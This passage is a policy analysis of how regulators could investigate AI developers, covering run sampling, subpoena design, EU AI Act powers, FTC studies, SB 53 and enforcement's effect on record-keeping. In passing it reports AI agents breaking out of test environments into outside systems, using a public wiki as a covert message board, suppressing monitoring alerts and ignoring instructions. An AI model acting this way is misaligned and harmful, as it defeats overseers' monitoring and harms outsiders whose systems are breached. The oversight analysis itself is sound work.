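A random sample of 36 clean runs would put an upper bound of about 8 percent on the incident rate, which is weak but informative. The few dozen documents that California says it received give no bound, because OpenAI selected them, and ten times as many selected the same way would not give one either. The documents describe incidents, so they prove that incidents happened, but not how often.

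A random sample of agent runs is good for finding a common problem that a company has played down, but it will probably miss rare disasters. If investigators find no incidents in a sample of 3,000 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1 percent. For a developer that carries out ten million runs a year, that would mean 10,000 incidents, which is a serious problem. Investigators would need three million clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one in a million.

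The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognize every incident they see. If they catch only a fraction *s* of them, the bound becomes about 3/(*ns*). Reviewers who miss half the incidents would get a bound of 0.2 percent from the same 3,000 runs. They may well miss some, because an agent's log can be very long and a harmful step can look like routine work. Investigators would probably need AI tools to read the logs, and they would have to test those tools on known incidents first.

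Runs are also not always independent. Hundreds of agents took part in the July intrusion, so one failure of the test environment affected hundreds of runs. An investigator who sampled 3,000 runs from a quiet month would learn almost nothing about a bad week in another month. The sample should therefore cover many dates and types of test, and the investigator should count separate failures as well as the runs they affected.

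### What a better demand would ask for

The investigator first needs a sampling frame, a complete list of the runs from which to draw a sample. It should cover a fixed period and include training, testing and internal use as well as the released product. For each run, the company would give the date, the purpose, the model and whether the agent could reach the internet. An FTC demand can require written reports, so the agency could probably make a company compile this list from its records even if it had none.

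The investigator should choose the sample only after receiving the list, so that the company cannot leave out awkward runs once it knows which ones matter. The list could still be incomplete, but the investigator can check it against computing records, since every run uses processor time. If the developer rents its computers, the FTC can send the cloud provider a separate demand for its billing records.

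For each selected run, the investigator needs the full log in its original digital form, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the responses it received. The company should also provide the test environment's network records, because they show what outside systems the agent contacted, and the agent's own description of its work may be wrong or misleading. Software could search these records for every run, which is a better way to look for rare intrusions than checking only the sample.

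The demand has to identify the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while experimenting with and training its models. If so, the state could learn very little about an experimental version from a clean record for the public one. The company should also keep each version runnable so an expert can repeat a suspicious task and see whether the behavior recurs.

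Monitoring records should include every alert, who reviewed it, how long that took and what they did. The demand should also cover when monitoring was switched off or changed, and by whom. These records could show whether OpenAI ignored warnings before July or never received them.

The investigator should then draw a separate sample from the runs that the monitors didn't flag. Suppose a developer made a million runs and its monitors flagged 2,000. If reviewers examined 3,000 of the other 998,000 and found three incidents, the best estimate would be about 1,000 undetected incidents. Because that estimate rests on only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 2,900, but even 200 would mean the monitors were missing something important.

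All of this depends on a definition of an incident, which California's figure of 80 lacks. The demand should specify, for example, whether an attempted escape counts if the environment blocked it, and it should require the company to list borderline cases separately. Otherwise two developers could report very different numbers because one counted more strictly.

OpenAI might object that its logs contain working methods for breaking into computers. This is a serious concern because a state office that stored the logs could become a target. Investigators could examine the most dangerous material on a secure computer at the company, as long as they choose which runs to examine and the company cannot alter the logs. Logs of internal tests should also raise fewer privacy problems than the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the newspapers' lawsuit, because they mostly record the agents' own activity.

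A demand for 3,000 identified runs is also easier to defend than one for "all materials", because it meets the *Morton Salt* requirement that a demand not be too indefinite and gives the company less reason to complain about the burden. But the runs must still exist when the investigator asks for them. The August letter's request that OpenAI preserve material related to the July intrusion would not cover ordinary runs in which nothing appeared to go wrong. If OpenAI routinely deletes those runs, an investigator could still study the known failures but could not calculate how common they were.

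## How does enforcement compare with standing powers to request information and test models?

A standing power lets an authority demand information from all companies of a certain kind, or test their products, without suspecting a violation. If developers already had to keep logs and show them to a regulator, investigators would lose fewer of them to routine deletion. The European Union has had standing powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. US agencies have a few weaker ones, and some members of Congress want more.

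### The EU's four powers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission enforces these rules itself, through its AI Office.

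| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance, or its scientific panel makes a justified request |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | Answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious concern |
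| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, answers misleadingly, refuses access or ignores a required measure |

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documents a provider must already draw up, plus "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. Like the FTC under *Morton Salt*, it does not need evidence of a violation, but its request must relate to the provider's duties under the Act.

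EU competition law distinguishes simple requests for information from binding decisions. A company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission requests the information by decision, it can also fine the company for not answering. The AI Office titled its first requests under the AI Act "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Despite that title, the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* instead reports that the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and that the company risks a fine only if it ignores both. Before fining a company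 under the Act, the Commission must give it the preliminary findings and hear its defence.

The FTC probably could not obtain a working copy of a frontier model, but the European Commission can request access to one. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, this access can be through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. These tests could answer questions that nobody at the company had studied, such as whether an agent keeps working on a forbidden task after its monitor fails. The Commission normally has to request documents first, but it can skip that step to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

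Before ordering measures under Article 93, the AI Office usually talks to the provider. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding, much as in a consent order (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would cost a developer sales, just as Volkswagen lost sales when CARB refused it a certificate. But CARB only had to withhold its approval, whereas an AI developer can release a model without prior approval, and the Commission then has to justify removing it.

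### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they kept people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions.

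Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission had not confirmed this. According to Agence Europe, which Cornelißen cites, the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

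Both US companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Euronews report that the Office judged those documents insufficient. The Office most likely started with companies it knew little about and turned to formal requests for the other two when conversation stopped producing enough information.

The questions then became more specific. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Panel members had contributed questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on October 9. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports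 that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

California says OpenAI refused to give it a list of every breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the European Commission, which was still assessing their answers in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outsiders do not know whether the replies contain a complete list. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January, which suggests that the replies had not resolved its concerns.

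### Learning from a blog post

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a company blog post". Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. However, Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both could be right if OpenAI published the post before notifying the EU or did both on the same day. The date of the notification would show whether the reporting duty gave officials any warning.

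The same uncertainty arose after OpenAI publicly confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks, while the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

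Even if the report had come earlier, the AI Office would have had little power to follow it up. Developers had been required to report since August 2025, but in July 2026 the Commission could not yet fine them for reporting late or demand the logs behind a report.

### Models that are not on the market

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented the cases as the first test of the Act's limits.

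The argument for the exemption, which Huxiu sets out, rests on three definitions. The term "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. Arguably, then, a developer that keeps a model in its laboratory and never intends to release it is not its provider and has no duties for it, however dangerous the model is.

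The Commission seems to favour another reading. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, well before release. The Act's preamble also excludes purely internal uses only if they do not affect people's rights, and an agent that has broken into somebody's database probably does affect those rights. But neither the guidelines nor the preamble can override the Act's definitions.

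Huxiu also observes that developers usually modify an existing frontier model rather than train one from scratch, so an experimental model may be a later version of a product already on sale. The exemption looks strongest for an entirely new model that the company has never sold, and weakest for a modified version of a released one. To tell these cases apart, the Commission would need to know how a company's models are related, and only the developer has that information.

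The dispute is less of an obstacle to information requests than to fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the Commission can ask about failed tests to judge how the companies assess the risks of those products. Its power to demand access to the experimental model is less clear. Stan says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the definitions make that uncertain.

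California avoids this problem because its claims of public nuisance and deception do not depend on whether OpenAI had released the models. One advantage of enforcement over a standing power written for a particular technology is that general laws often cover conduct that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the specialized law.

### The FTC's 6(b) studies

US federal law has no equivalent of Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act. The closest is the FTC's 6(b) study, which the agency can open without suspecting a violation.

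The FTC learned a good deal about contracts, but little about how models behaved, from its study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2024 it sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and information about how the partners made decisions about new products and how the deals affected competition. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had gained rights to revenue and varying degrees of control, and that the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services. The staff also found that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information that competitors could not get.

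A second study dealt more directly with the technology. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they made money from users' attention, processed what users wrote and approved chatbot characters. It also asked how they tested for harm, especially to children, before and after release. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings yet. An earlier study of nine social media and video companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024, by which time the companies had changed many of the practices it covered.

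The FTC tends to put the same questions to nine or fewer companies because, under a federal paperwork law, an agency generally needs White House approval to put them to ten or more. Nine would cover the leading US developers, but not an industry as large as the one the AI Office questioned in August.

A frontier developer would barely notice the direct penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order, which was $100 a day at the time of *Morton Salt* and has stayed below $1,000 a day after inflation adjustments. The FTC's main leverage is the threat of a court order, as it is with a civil investigative demand.

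### Reporting under SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

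SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face intrusion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI might qualify. But most of the 80 losses of control that California cites would probably not have been reportable, which helps explain why the attorney general used a subpoena.

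The summaries about internal use may be more valuable than the incident reports because they concern models the company has not released. But they still contain the developer's own assessment, without the logs needed to check it. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 adds an annual third-party audit, according to Huxiu.

In October 2026 the Trump administration demanded that AI companies immediately report and fix incidents like Claude's use of government websites. The demand is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it applies before any injury occurs. But no statute defines an incident or sets a penalty, so companies have to guess what they must report. The government's best way to enforce the demand may be its position as a large customer.

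### What resident bank examiners do

Banking has the most developed system of continuous supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, examines each one at least once every 12 to 18 months and permanently assigns teams to the largest. Examiners can read any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. They rate the bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as capital, management and liquidity, and privately tell it what to fix. The banks pay for this supervision through regular fees.

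Examiners also see documents that a plaintiff would not. Under federal law, a bank that shows its supervisor confidential legal advice keeps the right to withhold it from everyone else. A similar rule for AI would let a developer show an evaluator an internal audit run by its lawyers, like those Workday withheld from Derek Mobley, without having to give it to people suing the company.

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished supervision from enforcement in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009). New York's attorney general had asked national banks for information about their lending, but only federal authorities may supervise such banks. The Court held that the state could sue a bank for breaking state law but could not use the attorney general's own subpoenas to inspect the bank's records. Ordinary discovery in a lawsuit was acceptable because a judge would control it.

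Permanent access does not guarantee that an examiner notices a problem or acts on it. In January 2010, an OCC examiner discussed about 700 whistleblower complaints over sales practices with a senior manager at Wells Fargo, where employees were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The agency's own review, published in 2017, found no evidence that its staff had properly followed up on the complaints. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the pressure on employees in 2013, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued in 2015. Wells Fargo did not agree to pay $185 million to federal and city authorities until September 2016. The newspaper's reporting and the city's lawsuit thus did more to expose the problem than the OCC, which had staff at the bank.

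### Proposals for resident AI evaluators

A proposed US law, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

The AI Office is considering something similar. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission wants advice on whether this access should cover unreleased models, logs of internal use and incident records, and whether evaluators should stay continuously or visit periodically. It also asks what evaluators may publish and when a company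 may delay or redact their reports.

A resident evaluator could solve much of the sampling problem that Alabama's subpoena left unsolved. They could choose runs from the complete list as they happened, check that the logs existed, and ask engineers on site why an alert had gone unanswered. They would also observe ordinary operation, which a lawsuit about an incident rarely covers.

Bank examiners work for the government, but under the EU's version an embedded evaluator might work for a private organization that depends on developers for future access, as METR does. The Commission's call raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing a waiting period before they change jobs, which would reduce that dependence. But even government examiners can grow too close to a company. In 2009 a review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned from Columbia professor David Beim found that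 its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they examined.

### Speed, reach and depth

Standing powers should be faster because the regulator can ask before anything goes wrong, but in 2026 the difference was small. Alabama announced its subpoena to OpenAI the same day the AI Office sent its first requests, and the FTC issued its demands within days of Virkkunen confirming that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the AI Office's requests. But the EU's powers were three weeks old in August, so this is a poor guide to how quickly an established supervisor would act. Reporting deadlines should let such a supervisor start sooner than an agency that first has to read about an incident in the news.

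The clearest advantage of standing powers is that they can cover many companies at once. The AI Office could put the same copyright questions to more than 30 companies, and it has sent security questions to developers on several continents. If every developer had to count containment breaches by the same definition, officials could see whether OpenAI's record was unusual. California has a figure for only one company. An agency could subpoena the whole industry, but it would have to defend each demand as part of an investigation.

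Enforcement can reveal more about what people at a company knew, because it can draw on sworn testimony as well as internal messages. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act do not let the Commission search a developer's offices or question employees under oath. The Commission's powers are better suited to finding out how a model behaves, provided it uses Article 92 to test the model. A regulator that only reads written answers has to rely on the company's account of what its people knew and how its model behaves.

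How candid those answers are depends partly on the developer's future dealings with the regulator. A developer that expects to deal with the AI Office for years has a reason to protect its reputation there, while a defendant in a lawsuit may never meet the same officials again. But the AI Office also prepares fines, so a company will have its lawyers check its answers closely. Bank examiners have the same dual role, but they rely less on candour because they can inspect the records themselves.

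Standing powers also cost money when nothing is wrong. The regulator has to read 30 sets of answers, keep test equipment current and recruit engineers who could earn far more working for developers. For a lawsuit, a state can hire experts and let them go when the case ends. A government can make an industry pay for permanent staff, as the OCC does through its fees on banks. The EU charges very large online platforms a supervision fee under a separate law, but the AI Act as passed in 2024 has no equivalent.

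The EU has the strongest formal powers. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. But the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. US courts have enforced agency subpoenas for decades, so developers can predict fairly well what will happen if they refuse one.

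### Why requests need consequences

Europe has already tried a reporting duty without penalties. From August 2025, providers of new models had to publish summaries of their training data, but Euractiv reports that by August 2026 many had published only sketchy ones or none. Some of this was lawful, because the AI Act gives models already on the market until August 2027, but the Commission also had to send formal requests to companies that had ignored its informal ones. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated before the Commission could fine them, but they supplied less than it wanted.

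An open letter that Uuk describes makes the same point. Its signatories, who include advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Fines are unlikely to deter misleading answers that officials cannot detect. CARB, for example, accepted a misleading assurance from Audi in March 2015.

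The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows what can happen when a supervisor has information but does not use its authority. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had the legal power to escalate but were slow to use it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

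Enforcement in turn depends on knowledge gained through standing powers. Alabama had to base many of its questions on published sources. An office that already received regular incident counts and had tested the models could ask for particular runs by date and version, and would notice if any were missing from the reply.

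## Does the threat of enforcement reduce what companies record and disclose?

Subpoenas and standing requests for information collect records that a company has already made, so a company that expects them has a reason to make fewer. Each investigation could then leave the next investigator with less to find, and the company would know less about its own product.

The threat of enforcement may discourage a company from studying whether its product harms people. If a study finds a serious problem, a regulator or plaintiff can later demand the results and use them to show that the company knew. Under US law, that knowledge can turn carelessness into recklessness, for which a jury may award punitive damages. A company that never ran the study can truthfully say it did not know. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against the study, or supervise it themselves so that the company can claim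 attorney-client privilege. The company might also delete its logs sooner and publish less about its failures.

A company that counted only its own costs would run the study if

*B* > *C* + *pqK*

Here *B* is the money the company saves by learning about the risk, and *C* is the cost of the study. The last term is the expected legal cost of knowing, where *p* is the chance that the study finds a serious problem that the company then leaves unfixed, *q* is the chance that an opponent obtains the results, and *K* is the extra liability that follows. Suppose a study costs $0.5 million and would save $2 million. If *p* is 20 percent, *q* is 50 percent and *K* is $30 million, the expected legal cost is $3 million, so running the study would leave the company $1.5 million worse off on average.

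A lot depends on *p*. A company that fixes the problems it finds has much less to fear from a record of them. The formula also leaves out the legal risk of failing to test. The FTC based much of its case against Rite Aid on the company's failure to test, so ignorance is a poor defence where a company is legally expected to check.

### Meta's research on young users

In the fall of 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen gave Congress internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers' mental health. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee what followed (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He said Meta required researchers working on sensitive subjects to clear their plans, data and reports with lawyers assigned to them. He also said the company could halt a study partway through, and that it had outside contractors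 hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

In an early study from Sattizahn's work on virtual reality, 44 percent of headset users reported harm in the previous three weeks. Harm caused anxiety or stress for 47 percent of women and 23 percent of men. Sattizahn testified that Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

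Jason Sattizahn told senators in written answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), that lawyers had edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Five other current and former researchers joined him in giving Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office describes a "Social Issues Protocol" at Meta that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

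Meta denied the allegations. A spokesperson quoted by Fox News called them "nonsense" based on "selectively leaked internal documents". Meta said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety. It disputed that lawyers edited results or could reject projects. It said privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

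Sattizahn replied that his team had collected no identifying information and that the mother they interviewed had consented. He also said that the six whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage also rejected Meta's account. Some of these claims are compatible, since a company can approve 180 studies and still remove the most revealing questions from them.

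### Whether privilege covered the lawyers' advice

Documents from the time are better evidence than later testimony, and four such documents emerged in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia. In them, Meta researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them between November 2022 and July 2023. Meta had handed the documents over in discovery, then claimed privilege and took them back.

The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* summarizes internal Meta communications. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove findings showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits. This is the most direct evidence that the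 threat of enforcement reduces what companies record, because it ties changes in particular research to that threat.

On October 23, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to return the documents to the District. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that a client uses to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause but expressly did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

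In January 2026, two California courts considered the same documents and refused to apply the crime-fraud exception. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports the federal ruling. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice filed in support of Meta, describes both. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that advice about the direction of future research stays privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence of the research or conceals it in litigation.

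In July 2026, the District's highest court denied Meta's request to overturn Williams's orders, as MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reported. The court found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision does not settle which judge was right.

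Under the California rulings, a lawyer can confidentially advise a company not to begin a study. The business groups' brief defends such advice as routine. A company usually breaks no law by failing to look for a bad result, though destroying one can be a crime. Lawyers also warn employees against presenting speculation as the company's conclusion, and the brief cites a guide called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". An engineer's careless guess can mislead a jury, but engineers who learn to avoid written guesses may also keep quiet about correct ones.

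Meta's lawyers did not prevent damaging records from surviving. When several states took the company to trial in August 2026, the court heard of one internal document that described teenagers as "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Meta settled with 47 states later that month, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes newly unredacted documents that also record Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health.

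Meta is only one company, and it faced leaks, hearings, private lawsuits and government investigations at about the same time. The documents show that legal risk influenced its research, but they cannot show how much research Meta would have done without enforcement.

### Evidence from medicine, cars and aviation

Doctors and hospitals have faced a similar choice for decades. In *Hospital Disclosure Practices* (2003), Lamb, Studdert and colleagues surveyed risk managers at a national sample of US hospitals. The managers were much less willing to tell a patient about preventable harm than about equally serious unpreventable harm. Hospitals with major concerns about malpractice suits were twice as likely as others to be reluctant to disclose preventable harm. But the managers were answering about hypothetical cases, and the more worried hospitals may have differed in other ways.

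Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada and found less sign of a legal effect. Doctors in the two countries had similar attitudes to disclosing errors and similar experience of doing so, even though Canada's malpractice system is milder. The researchers suggested that the culture of medicine might be a greater obstacle to disclosure than the law.

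Disclosing errors may not increase a hospital's legal costs. After the University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010). The study covered one health system and had no comparison group, so part of the fall may have had other causes.

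The car industry offers an example but no good measurement, because nobody can count the notes that employees did not take. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars with an ignition switch that could slip and disable the air bags. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom the company hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A company presentation from 2008 had also told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap".

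In 2001 Denmark made reports of aviation safety incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection alone may not explain the increase.

These studies deal with whether people report errors they already know about. A company's decision to investigate an unknown risk is harder to observe, and researchers lack good measurements of how liability affects it.

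### The case that discovery improves records

Gorga and Halberstam (2014), in *Litigation Discovery and Corporate Governance*, argue that the prospect of discovery has led US companies to keep better records. A company that may have to produce its emails must be able to store and search them, and to stop automatic deletion when a lawsuit begins. An industry of consultants now helps companies do this. Gorga and Halberstam also argue that managers can use these systems to monitor their staff, and that the threat of discovery pushes boards to investigate suspected wrongdoing themselves.

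One of their main examples is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware case. The directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement or learning what the company was worth. The shareholders' lawyers established this through discovery, and the court held that the directors had failed to inform themselves. Boards responded with longer meetings and much more documentation.

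Gorga and Halberstam consider it implausible that discovery leads companies to destroy evidence routinely. Companies need records to do business and deal with regulators, and they cannot predict which ones will help them in a future case. Deleting files also leaves electronic traces. The Volkswagen case supports both sides, since employees deleted documents but the company later recovered many of them.

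Their evidence consists of court cases, legal rules and business practices, and does not include measurements of how many records companies kept under stronger and weaker discovery rules. Their best examples also come from disputes between shareholders and directors, where a careful record helps the defence because Delaware courts generally respect a board's decision if its members informed themselves first. A study that finds a hazard is far less welcome to a company's lawyers. The reply about destruction concerns existing documents, while Meta's researchers complained mostly about questions they could not ask.

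Discovery could therefore lead a company to keep better records of meetings and routine decisions but do less voluntary research into harm.

### What AI developers did after the subpoenas

Frontier AI developers kept publishing after the first subpoenas. OpenAI released its reports on suppressed alerts and on the difficulty of supervising more capable models after the subpoenas from Alabama and California. Anthropic already knew of the FTC's investigation when it disclosed Claude's actions on real websites.

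This is only weak evidence against a chilling effect, because the EU's reporting duty and the White House's demand for immediate incident reports also pushed the companies to disclose. Publications cannot show whether a developer has started sending safety studies through its lawyers, shortened its log retention or dropped questions from its tests. No public data covers these practices for the period since July.

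California's lawsuit may affect what companies record and disclose more than the subpoenas do, because it shows developers how a government can use their disclosures. The California Attorney General relied on OpenAI's own admission of how often it had lost control of its agents. A company that had not counted its incidents could not have disclosed that number. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which gives other developers a reason to write vaguer ones. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, too recent for anyone to observe a change in what companies record.

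Developers have a commercial reason, which Meta lacked, to keep studying failures. Customers will not trust an agent that ignores its instructions, so finding out why it does so improves the product, and *B* in the formula above is large. Agents also produce logs automatically, whereas a survey about harm exists only if someone decides to run it. Fear of legal action is therefore more likely to affect how long a developer keeps its logs, and whether anyone analyzes them, than whether it makes them. The commercial reason is weaker for risks that fall mainly on outsiders, such as a break-in during a test of a model the company may never sell.

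### When investigators ask the evaluator

The FTC's interest in METR creates a different problem, because developers usually give outside evaluators access voluntarily. An evaluator's report on a dangerous ability could become evidence against the company that invited the test. The developer might respond by offering less access, demanding that the evaluator delete its notes, or hiring the evaluator through a law firm and claiming privilege. A small nonprofit also has to spend money on lawyers to answer a demand that it could have spent on testing.

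However, if investigators could not demand records held by outsiders, a company could use those outsiders to hide what it knew. Sattizahn accused Meta of using its contractors this way. Outside evaluators would also be less useful as independent witnesses.

Capelouto and Gold reported the FTC's investigation of METR on September 30, 2026, so there has been little time for evaluation agreements to change. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing evaluations from before and after that date. Because a count of evaluations would miss a shift to shallower ones, they would need to know which model version the evaluator received, how many days it had, whether it could read the agents' logs and what it was free to publish.

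### Duties to keep records

A government could require developers to keep agent logs, monitoring alerts and old model versions for a fixed period. Similarly, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron, the United States began requiring accounting firms to keep records of public company audits for seven years. Such a rule takes the decision away from the person who might want to delete the records, and gives investigators a complete set to sample at random.

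A rule requiring companies to retain logs would add storage costs and create privacy and security risks. Users' conversations would remain available to hackers and litigants for longer, as the court order to preserve ChatGPT's logs showed, and logs of cyber tests contain working attack methods. The rule also would not make anyone study the logs. To ensure that, the government would have to require particular tests, but companies might then run only those, and the tests could soon be out of date.

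A person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can already go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not yet begun. In civil cases, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Federal judges, however, can impose the harshest sanctions for lost electronic data only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data. That rule protects parties who make honest mistakes, but it also lets off some whose intent nobody can prove. Harsher penalties would catch more of those parties but encourage companies to keep everything, including personal data they should delete.

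### Aviation's bargain

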